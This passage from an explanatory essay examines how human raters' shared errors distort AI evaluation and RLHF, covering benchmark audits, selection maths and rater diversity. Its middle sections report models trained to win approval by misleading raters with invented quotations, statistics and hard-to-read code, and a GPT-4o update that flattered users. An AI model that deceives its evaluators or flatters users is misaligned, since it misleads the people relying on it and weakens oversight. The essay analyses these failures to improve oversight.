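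The manual audit is better evidence. The researchers looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2 percent of the "faithful" summaries in AggreFact-CNN, 7 percent in DiverSumm, 14 percent in HaluEval and 40 percent in AggreFact-Other. A person then checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged in up to 25 of these summaries from each benchmark. Excluding HaluEval, 37 of the 51 flagged sentences were unsupported. So some summaries labeled "faithful" do contain errors, although the person knew that the judges had flagged every sentence under review.

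The researchers also found signs of averaging within single sentences. They took two datasets in which people had labeled each sentence and had an AI model split the sentences into about five claims each. The average scores matched the labels better for all five judges on both datasets. One sentence labeled "faithful" said that a resolution had passed with unanimous support, when the source said only that "the ayes have it". But only nine of the 20 flagged sentences that a person checked contained a real error, so the judges were often wrong about these smaller claims.

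Even a perfect judge couldn't show whether raters noticed an error and forgave it or never saw it. If raters follow the strict rule of rejecting any summary in which they find a false sentence, but check only two of its six sentences at random, they will reject it 33 percent of the time when one sentence is false and 80 percent of the time when three are. Their labels will therefore track the average accuracy of the sentences, even though the raters never calculate that average.

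If five raters on a panel each check two sentences at random, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them finds the summary's only false sentence. But if they all accept any summary that is mostly right, none of them will reject the summary. Because the benchmarks have only one label per summary, the study can't show which of these happened or how often raters made the same error.

### Three expert reviews of each coding problem

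The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether AI models can fix real problems in software. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests check the result. A badly designed test can reject a correct solution.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company hired professional developers in 2024 to remove flawed problems from the SWE-bench coding benchmark. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, there were 93 developers, with three separately reviewing each problem. They started with 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. In a review of the benchmark, Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10 percent of these were flawed, largely because three people had checked each one.

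OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model often failed to solve them. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems. Because of how the problems were chosen, this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the 500 even if none of the others is flawed.

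The developers in 2024 judged test problems, not AI outputs, so their error rate may not apply to raters. It is also hard to tell how correlated their errors were. A blog post by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, suggests that one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a problem. If so, all three reviewers missed each remaining flaw or thought it was minor. But independent errors could also produce many such cases. Suppose the roughly 1,200 problems they removed were all flawed and the 82 were the only flawed ones they kept. If three reviewers each independently overlooked 40 percent of flaws, all three would overlook the same 6.4 percent, or about 82 problems.

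The flaws suggest why several experts might miss the same one. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. Someone who reads the tests alongside the official solution will see the function in both and may notice nothing wrong. The flaw becomes obvious when a model solves the problem correctly but fails the tests because it gave the function a different name. The later auditors could start from problems that models had failed, so they had a reason to suspect the tests.

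OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew its recommendation after a further audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first examined models' attempts and selected 286 of the 731 problems. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code judged 200 of these to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each problem, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. The engineers were more likely to report that the tests were too weak to reject an incomplete solution. This was their most common complaint about 9.4 percent of the benchmark's problems, compared with 4.1 percent for the AI agents.

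### When experts share assumptions

An expert who knows something the other raters don't can correct an error they share if the developer takes the objection seriously. Suppose the developer replaces one of the five raters of the file-opening program with a security specialist, who catches the bug 90 percent of the time. The chance that at least one rater catches it rises from 67 to 96 percent. But a majority catches it only 17 percent of the time, because the others usually outvote the specialist.

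Filling the whole panel with specialists would solve this problem only for errors that their training covers. For example, five economists might all accept a statistical analysis because its method is standard in economics, and miss that the survey behind it left out people without phones, which a survey researcher might notice immediately.

Experts can also learn a standard that people outside their field wouldn't accept. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim et al., 2026), 24 students labeled sentences from TED talks using Appraisal theory, a linguistic theory of how people express opinions. The theory distinguishes feelings, judgments of people's behavior and evaluations of things. The students learned it in one class, and one senior researcher with experience in the theory provided the gold-standard labels. A linguist who rejected the theory might disagree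 with many of these labels despite understanding every sentence.

Raters with the same training don't always agree, though. The students' agreement was low, even though they had taken the same class and discussed difficult examples together. Expert reviewers of scientific papers also notice different things. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that different reviewers' comments on papers in Nature journals overlapped by only 28 percent. But this figure covers only the problems they mentioned, so they could still all have missed the same one.

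Experts may miss the same error because none of them looks where it is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists evaluate human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One AI reviewer reported an error in a paper's code that, if real, would make the paper's main data wrong. The scientist who assessed this comment wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the code to find it. More reviewers who read only the paper would not have helped. Confirming such errors also takes work, and one scientist who judged that an AI reviewer seemed correct admitted to not having read all of the code first.

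### Checks that change the evidence

Running code or consulting a source gives raters evidence beyond the answer itself and can also settle a disagreement. If the security specialist gives the path "/safedir-private/salaries.txt", the developer can run the program and see that it opens the file, which settles the question regardless of the other four votes. Asking every rater who rejects a program to give an input that makes it fail would also reduce false alarms.

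Running code helps less if all raters run the same tests, just as fact-checking helps less if they all start with the same claims. Suppose five raters are testing code that handles addresses, and only one of the ten kinds of address worth trying reveals the bug. If the developer assigns each rater two kinds that no other rater has, together they will cover all ten.

Shared automated tests have the same weakness. The SWE-bench audits found that tests can reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones, and every rater who trusts them will repeat the mistake. Sources can also mislead everyone, as in the earlier example of an outdated page about a town's mayor. Developers could ask raters to record which tests they ran and which pages they read, so that agreement based on one test or page doesn't count as several independent checks.

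For long texts, a developer can ask raters to judge each sentence. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that an AI detector passed most summaries when it judged them as a whole, but caught significantly more false ones when it checked them in segments. The study tested only AI systems, but people might benefit too, because they would have to consider every sentence instead of relying on an overall impression.

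Judging each sentence also creates more chances for false alarms, so how the developer combines the votes matters. Suppose three raters check a ten-sentence summary. Each rater catches 70 percent of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 5 percent of supported ones, and their errors are independent.

| How the developer combines the votes | Good summaries rejected | Summaries with one false sentence rejected |
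|---|---|---|
| Each rater rejects the summary if any sentence seems false, and the majority decides | 35% | 91% |
| The majority decides on each sentence, and one rejected sentence is enough to reject the summary | 7% | 80% |

When raters vote on each sentence, the panel rejects far fewer good summaries. It also catches fewer bad ones, but the 91 percent figure includes bad summaries that raters rejected because they misjudged a correct sentence. If none of the three raters knows enough to recognize the false sentence, neither method will catch it reliably.

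Some errors are too expensive to check, or no rater in the pool knows how to check them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the reward model's training according to how well each rater is likely to judge an answer. In the paper's test, the resulting reward models gave more weight to features such as factual accuracy. For the file-opening program, a developer could give less weight to approvals from raters who don't know about file security, but the developer would first have to realize that the program raises a security question.

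## Outputs trained to win raters' approval

Bad guidelines, tight deadlines and gaps in knowledge make raters misjudge whatever outputs they receive. RLHF adds a different problem because it changes the outputs themselves, making the kinds of answer that raters score highly more common. A mistake that fools nearly every rater can score as well as a correct answer, while one that fools only a tenth of them scores poorly, so training favors mistakes that most raters miss.

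### Selecting the highest score

We can write the average score that n raters give an output as

s = q + b + e/√n,

where q is the output's quality, b is the bias that all the raters share, and e is one rater's individual error. As in the earlier scoring example, suppose b has a standard deviation of 1 point and e has one of 2 points. Quality also varies from output to output, with a standard deviation of 1, and all three are independent and normally distributed.

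Now suppose the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of many outputs. The strength of this selection, i, is how far the winner's score lies above the average score, measured in standard deviations of the scores. Picking the best of 100 outputs gives an i of about 2.5. On average, the winner is better than a typical output by

i × Var(q) / √(Var(q) + Var(b) + Var(e)/n),

and its shared bias is higher by the same expression with Var(b) on top.

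| Raters per output | Gain in quality per unit of selection | Gain in shared bias per unit of selection | Gain in each from the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.02 points |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.50 points |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.69 points |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.77 points |

More raters make the selection more efficient, but they increase both gains by the same proportion, because the ratio between them, Var(b)/Var(q), doesn't depend on n. If a point of shared bias does as much harm as a point of quality does good, the developer gets no net benefit at any panel size. A reward model trained on thousands of ratings averages out individual errors much as a large panel does, so it is probably close to the bottom row.

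The result is worse on questions that the model can't answer. If all its answers are equally wrong, selection can't improve quality and can only increase the bias. Each unit of selection then increases the bias by 0.45 with one rater and by 1 with unlimited raters.

### Which mistakes survive

Selection also changes which mistakes raters see. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake equally often. Each rater notices each of nine kinds 80 percent of the time and the tenth 10 percent of the time. The developer keeps the outputs that a majority of raters accept.

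| Raters per output | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of these with the hidden mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 33% |
| 3 | 19% | 51% |
| 5 | 15% | 66% |

The larger panel lets fewer mistakes through, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones that nearly every rater misses. If the developer trains the next model on outputs that five raters accepted, and that model makes the remaining mistakes in the same proportions, a single rater's false positive rate rises from 27 to 66 percent, and the rate for a majority of five rises from 15 to 67 percent.

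The raters are as skilled as before, and their false positive rate on gold items made from the old model's outputs would still be 27 percent, so a developer who relied on those items wouldn't notice the change.

### Confident wording

For selection to work this way, raters must share biases that a model can exploit. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested two possible sources of such bias, assertive wording and complex wording. They had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to write assertively, cautiously, simply or in complex language, though some outputs were generated without one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each output, and the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves to provide a more careful standard for comparison.

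The table shows how often each group reported two kinds of error, leaving out cases where the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: crowdworkers | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
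| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

In cautious outputs, crowdworkers reported factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive outputs they did so only about one eleventh as often. They also missed more cases where an assertive output misrepresented the user's request. Their reported rate was 2.6 percent, compared with the researchers' 19.3 percent. Complex wording didn't noticeably affect how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, but it seems to have made repetition harder for them to notice.

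The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 outputs of each style (24.6 percent is about 15 outputs) and knew what they were testing. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up, but many probably didn't, since their pay implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of outputs.

The study suggests that whole panels missed these errors. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers combined four crowdworkers' marks on each output by majority vote. If they did the same here, most of the people who saw an assertive factual error usually missed it. But a majority vote can make individual raters seem more careless than they are. If four people each independently notice a quarter of the errors, and ties count as half, their combined marks will include only 16 percent of the errors.

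More assertive outputs also received higher overall quality scores from a separate group of raters (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models also differed in other ways.

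### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training directly. They compared how accurately people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading:** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 people hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.
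- **Programming:** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. The raters were 10 students with experience in Python, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $2 for "unsure" and $1 for a confident mistake.

The researchers hired 45 and 20 people and kept those who did well enough in a trial. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so nobody could read one carefully in three minutes.

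For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

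Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but raters approved more of them. The false positive rates below come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column is a calculation that assumes every wrong output is equally likely to fool a rater.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate | Wrong outputs a majority of five would accept |
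|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 33% to 77% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 44% to 84% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 16% to 46% |

Before training, a majority of five raters on the reading task would accept fewer wrong answers than a single rater would. After training, the majority would accept more than the single rater, because the typical rater now accepted wrong answers.

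Error rates rose for 71 and 76 percent of the raters on the reading task and 90 percent of those on the programming task, so a few gullible people don't explain the results. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, which shows that they didn't make less effort.

The raters' comments suggest why they were misled. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations and economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also chose real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, contradicted itself less, and made subtler errors about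 cause and effect.

On the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one case, a rater noticed a missing condition in the untrained model's clearly organized program, which passed 58 percent of the dataset's tests. The trained model's version passed only 33 percent, but the rater couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests and approved it when all three passed. The trained model's programs also had fewer of the obvious faults that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

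Raters often miss bugs anyway, but these results suggest that training can make the bugs harder to find.

### Criticism of the training setup

Wen and colleagues describe their method as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that serious bugs made it unrealistic. They found three problems in the code for the reading task:

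- Neither reward model saw the passage while scoring answers, so neither could check whether an answer was right.
- The model in training saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage. GPT-4o judged that this left out necessary information for 86 to 89 percent of the examples.
- In the critics' own runs of the code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time.

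This is close to the case where quality doesn't vary. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so training could increase the reward only by making the arguments sound better.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but this result suggests that the choice of model or the instructions also mattered.

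They didn't repeat the human study, so they don't know whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Training could reduce the number of wrong answers and also make the remaining ones more convincing. If 51 of 100 answers are wrong and a rater accepts 47 percent of those, the rater accepts 24 wrong answers. If training reduces the wrong answers to 28 but raises the false positive rate to 70 percent, the rater accepts 20. The model is then more useful overall, even though raters catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

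The criticism of the programming experiment is weaker. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense ones. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In a reply included in an online version of the critique by Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team says it deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The team adds that popular training software often shortens texts, that smaller companies may be unable to afford longer ones, and that it never rewarded or requested deception. A commenter on another copy of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, objects that the original paper presented its setup as natural and that readers understood it that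 way.

The critics have the better case about ordinary training, since a developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about. But they don't dispute that the raters, who did have the passage, accepted more wrong answers. So the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real raters can't tell the difference either, as may happen with a long program or a question about an unfamiliar branch of medicine.

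### A flattering update to ChatGPT

A well-known case involved users of a commercial product instead of paid raters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version "aimed to please the user" by flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

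The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials responded well. The testers' instructions told them to consider tone and style but didn't mention sycophancy.

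OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The company could therefore collect far more feedback from users than from any pool of paid raters, but no amount of feedback would cancel out a preference for flattery that many users shared.

The episode shows what people approve of, but not how often they believed something false, since someone can enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant without being convinced. A thumbs-up for flattery may not be an error by the user's own taste, but it often is given OpenAI's stated aim of helping people make decisions.

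### Persuasion without a right answer

Newer models are also very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade participants in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader.

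Elite debaters, including four world champions, increased agreement with policies by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. They had chosen the policies and spent about eight hours on paid research, but the AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

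The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. This suggests that much of the AI systems' advantage came from how much information they could provide, which raters can also respond to. The advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that the researchers compared.

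These results measure changes in opinion and donations, not how many false claims people accepted. Most policy questions have no established correct answer, and a person who changes their mind after reading accurate information hasn't made an error. The researchers also told the AI systems to persuade people, whereas raters are asked to judge outputs. Similarly, in *This House Debates AI*, panels of five raters judged 100 debates between an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, and experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2 percent, so raters found it about as convincing as its opponents, but the win rate doesn't measure whether its claims were true.

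Of these studies, only those by Hosking et al. and Wen et al. compared people's verdicts with a standard of correctness, and both used models from 2024 or earlier. The persuasion results make it plausible that current models could mislead raters more effectively, but they don't show that ordinary training makes models do so.

### Correcting for length and style

If raters favor confident answers, a developer can measure this preference and subtract it. One way is to write two versions of the same answer, with identical facts, and ask raters to choose between them. Suppose they pick the confident version 60 percent of the time. The developer then models the chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as

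σ(r₁ − r₂ + βd).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the answers' corrected scores, and σ is the function used in reward-model training. The variable d is 1 if only answer 1 is confident, −1 if only answer 2 is, and 0 otherwise. The 60 percent result gives a β of 0.41.

Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer a confident answer to a cautious one with different content. Without the correction, the confident answer scores 0.20 higher. With it, the cautious answer scores 0.21 higher, because confidence alone should have won over more than 55 percent of raters.

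Removing part of the shared bias changes the ratio of the gain in quality to the gain in bias, which adding raters does not do. In the selection example, suppose confidence accounts for half the variance of the shared bias and the developer removes its effect completely. With unlimited raters, the gain in quality per unit of selection rises from 0.71 to 0.82, and the gain in bias falls from 0.71 to 0.41.

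But the correction removes only biases the developer has thought to measure. A model can still learn to exploit others, such as a preference for invented statistics. The correction can also be too weak for wrong answers, where it matters most. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a confident tone makes people overlook errors, so its effect may be larger for wrong answers than for the correct ones a developer would probably use to measure β.

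Correcting for length can also penalize useful detail. The raters in that study preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem, so subtracting a fixed amount for every extra word would be wrong for some lengths. To separate the effect of length from that of detail, a developer could instead compare a full answer with a padded version that contains the same information.

### Rewarding results that can be checked

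A developer can avoid raters' biases by rewarding correct results directly. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for choosing the right answer on the reading task, or for passing all of a problem's tests on the programming task, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards.

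The reward for the reading task depended only on the choice of answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments. Raters often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". A developer who also wants good explanations would still need a way to judge them.

The check must also be thorough. The original programming reward automatically checked whether a program passed two tests, and training with it produced programs that misled people. The problems had 34 tests on average, and requiring programs to pass all of them gave much better results. Training on a benchmark with weak tests, like some that OpenAI audited, could therefore teach a model to write programs that only look finished.

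Many outputs have no such check. A program can run the code in an answer, but developers still need people or models to judge whether advice about a divorce is sensible or whether a summary leaves out the most important point.

### Collecting new ratings during training

As training changes a model's outputs, an old reward model may score answers unlike any it was trained on. It might give a high score to an answer that repeats "Great question!" ten times, although any rater would reject it. If the developer collects ratings of the new outputs and retrains the reward model on them, the reward model can learn to score such answers lower.

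New ratings don't help with mistakes that the raters accept. If the model writes a program with the "/safedir" bug and most raters still try only the obvious addresses, they will reward the bug again. In the example with ten kinds of mistake, a second round with the same five-person panels would raise the hidden mistake's share of accepted errors from 66 to 97 percent.

Raters need new information between rounds to break this cycle. A security specialist could examine some of the latest programs, find the bug and show the other raters how to test for it. The developer could then make gold items from those programs. ChatGPT users' complaints about the GPT-4o update were another source of information. Flattery may be easier to notice over many conversations than in a single reply rated with a thumbs-up.

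Developers can also repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison during training. They would take questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, mix the two sets of answers, and ask raters to judge them without knowing which set each came from. If raters accept more of the newer wrong answers, training is making errors harder to detect. About 65 judgments of each set would usually be enough to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 41 to 65 percent, but detecting a rise from 41 to 50 percent would take almost 500. These figures assume independent judgments, so a developer who asks several raters about the same answers would need more.

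## Whether a more varied pool makes fewer shared errors

Training a model to win raters' approval favors the mistakes that most raters miss, so a developer might try to recruit people who miss different things. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Something causes raters to make the same errors.
2. The causes lead different groups of raters to make errors on different items.
3. The raters in each group are accurate enough to be worth adding.
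4. The developer combines their verdicts in a way that uses the differences.

Guidelines, deadlines, chatbots and gaps in knowledge can all cause shared errors. Recruiting different people changes some of these causes, but it doesn't change the items being rated. If a sentence is ambiguous or a bug is well hidden, new raters may make the same mistake as the old ones.

### How much extra groups can add

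How much a developer gains from several groups depends on two correlations. Let ρw be the correlation between the errors of two raters from the same group, and ρb the correlation for two raters from different groups. In a very large panel with equal numbers from g groups, a share 1/g of the pairs of raters come from the same group. The average correlation is therefore ρw/g + ρb(1 − 1/g), and the ceiling on the effective number of raters is

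1 / (ρw/g + ρb(1 − 1/g)).

The table shows this ceiling when ρw is 0.4.

| Number of groups | Ceiling if ρb = 0.3 | Ceiling if ρb = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Two groups with a ρb of 0.1 have a higher ceiling than any number of groups with a ρb of 0.3, so a developer gains more from finding one group that makes different errors than from adding many that make similar ones.

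Small panels stay well below these ceilings. Four raters from one group average out as much error as 1.8 independent raters. Taking one rater from each of four groups instead would raise this to 2.1 if ρb is 0.3, or to 3.1 if it is 0.1.

The developer also has to make each panel varied. Four raters drawn at random from a pool of four equal groups come from four different groups only 9 percent of the time. With a ρb of 0.1, random panels average out as much error as 2.6 independent raters, compared with 3.1 if the developer picks one rater from each group.

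### When one group's errors offset another's

Two groups' errors can even be negatively correlated, so that raters in one group are more likely to be right where those in the other are wrong. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that this is possible for computer programs. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model, which assumes that any given input is equally difficult for all programmers, to let programmers who use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing, find different inputs difficult.

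For raters, let θA and θB be the difficulty functions of groups A and B. If one rater from each group judges a random item, the chance that both are wrong is

mA × mB + Cov(θA, θB),

where mA and mB are the groups' average error rates. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both groups. It is negative if the items that are hard for one group tend to be easier for the other, and only then are the two groups' errors negatively correlated.

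Suppose half of the items are medical and half are legal. Nurses are wrong on 10 percent of the medical items and 30 percent of the legal ones, and paralegals have the reverse error rates. Two nurses will both be wrong on 5 percent of all items, but a nurse and a paralegal will both be wrong on only 3 percent. Independent errors would give 4 percent. The correlation between two raters' errors is 0.06 if they are from the same group and −0.06 if they are from different groups. In a large panel with equal numbers of each group, these correlations cancel, so the effective number of raters grows without limit as the panel grows.

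A few items that are hard for everyone would change this. If one item in ten contains an invented citation that 70 percent of each group accepts, and the rest are still half medical and half legal, ρb rises from −0.06 to 0.07. The mixed panel then has a ceiling of 8.3, compared with 6.0 for nurses alone.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for the programs that Knight and Leveson collected, and a negative one for an experiment described in the review as "rather a contrived one".

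Mixing raters from two groups, A and B, can still help when the groups' errors are positively correlated. The chance that a rater from A and a rater from B are both wrong is at most the average of the chance for two raters from A and the chance for two raters from B. It is lower whenever the groups differ even slightly in which items they find difficult.

### Programs from two universities

Knight and Leveson's experiment lets us test whether people from different places make different errors. Nine of the 27 programs came from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California at Irvine. Knight and Leveson published how many test cases each program failed, and how many each Virginia program failed in common with each Irvine program. We can use these counts to compare pairs of programs from the same university with pairs from different ones.

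| Pairs of programs | Number of pairs | Average joint failures in a million tests | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same university | 189 | 14.7 | 0.37 |
| Different universities | 162 | 10.9 | 0.36 |

Pairs of programs from different universities failed together about a quarter less often than pairs from the same university, but still about 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. That difference between the pairs could be due to chance, because a few programs account for most of the joint failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 test cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too.

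Differences in experience didn't reliably keep the students from making the same errors either. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that also appeared in other programs.

Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, explain that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. Similarly, one rater might accept the "/safedir" program because she didn't think of folders with similar names, and another because he trusted a chatbot's review. So finding that two groups think differently doesn't show that their errors are less correlated.

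Combining programs helped despite the correlation. The average program failed on about 700 of the million test cases, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in their reply. The critics had two main objections:

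- The students wrote their programs for a class, without a strict development method or enough testing.
- A later experiment at UCLA, with six programs in six languages, found few identical faults. Of 82 faults that the programmers removed before the programs passed their acceptance tests, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answer the first objection by pointing out that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. To the second, they reply that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. They also say they could find no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

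Knight and Leveson also argue that the six languages created little real variety. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, so the programs differed mostly in superficial ways. Their own specification was six pages long and left the choice of algorithms to the students.

Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, and their reply presents the critics' views selectively. But they have the better case in arguing that working separately doesn't make failures independent. A NASA team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that the failures weren't independent. None of this shows how professionals would have done. Knight and Leveson agree that experience might change the results, though they suggest that students could make more varied mistakes than professionals.

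The argument about the six languages also applies to raters. A developer could recruit people in six countries and give them all the same detailed guideline and worked examples. If the guideline determines most verdicts, the raters' different backgrounds will have little effect.

### Politically balanced crowds

Political variety could help more than adding raters from a second university because people on the left and right may make opposite errors. Suppose raters score the accuracy of news stories, and their errors have three independent parts. Political lean has a variance of 1 and pushes the two sides in opposite directions. A tendency to believe well-written stories also has a variance of 1 but affects both sides equally. Personal error has a variance of 3.

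The correlation is then 0.4 between raters on the same side and 0 between raters on opposite sides. Using equal numbers from each side doubles the ceiling from 2.5 to 5. The political errors cancel out, but the tendency to believe well-written stories remains. Two groups can therefore share a bias even when the correlation between them is 0, because their opposing biases can hide it.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested how well politically balanced crowds judge news. Facebook gave the researchers 207 articles that its systems had selected for fact-checking. The researchers showed 1,128 Americans the headline and opening of 20 articles each, and told half of them who had published each article. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

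The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When people knew the publisher, the average rating of a balanced crowd of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 people the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

This comparison favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less individual error than one fact-checker's rating. By a rough calculation, a crowd whose ratings correlate at 0.66 with the average would correlate at about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. That is still impressive, given that the crowd's raters read only a headline and a few lines.

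The crowds stopped improving at about 26 people. When its members knew the publisher, a crowd of that size had an 86 percent chance of rating an article that most fact-checkers considered true above one that they didn't. On the 102 articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, performance leveled off at 90 to 92 percent. If people's errors had been independent, larger crowds would have kept improving. Balanced crowds therefore still share some errors by the fact-checkers' standard, perhaps because some articles can't be judged from the headline and opening.

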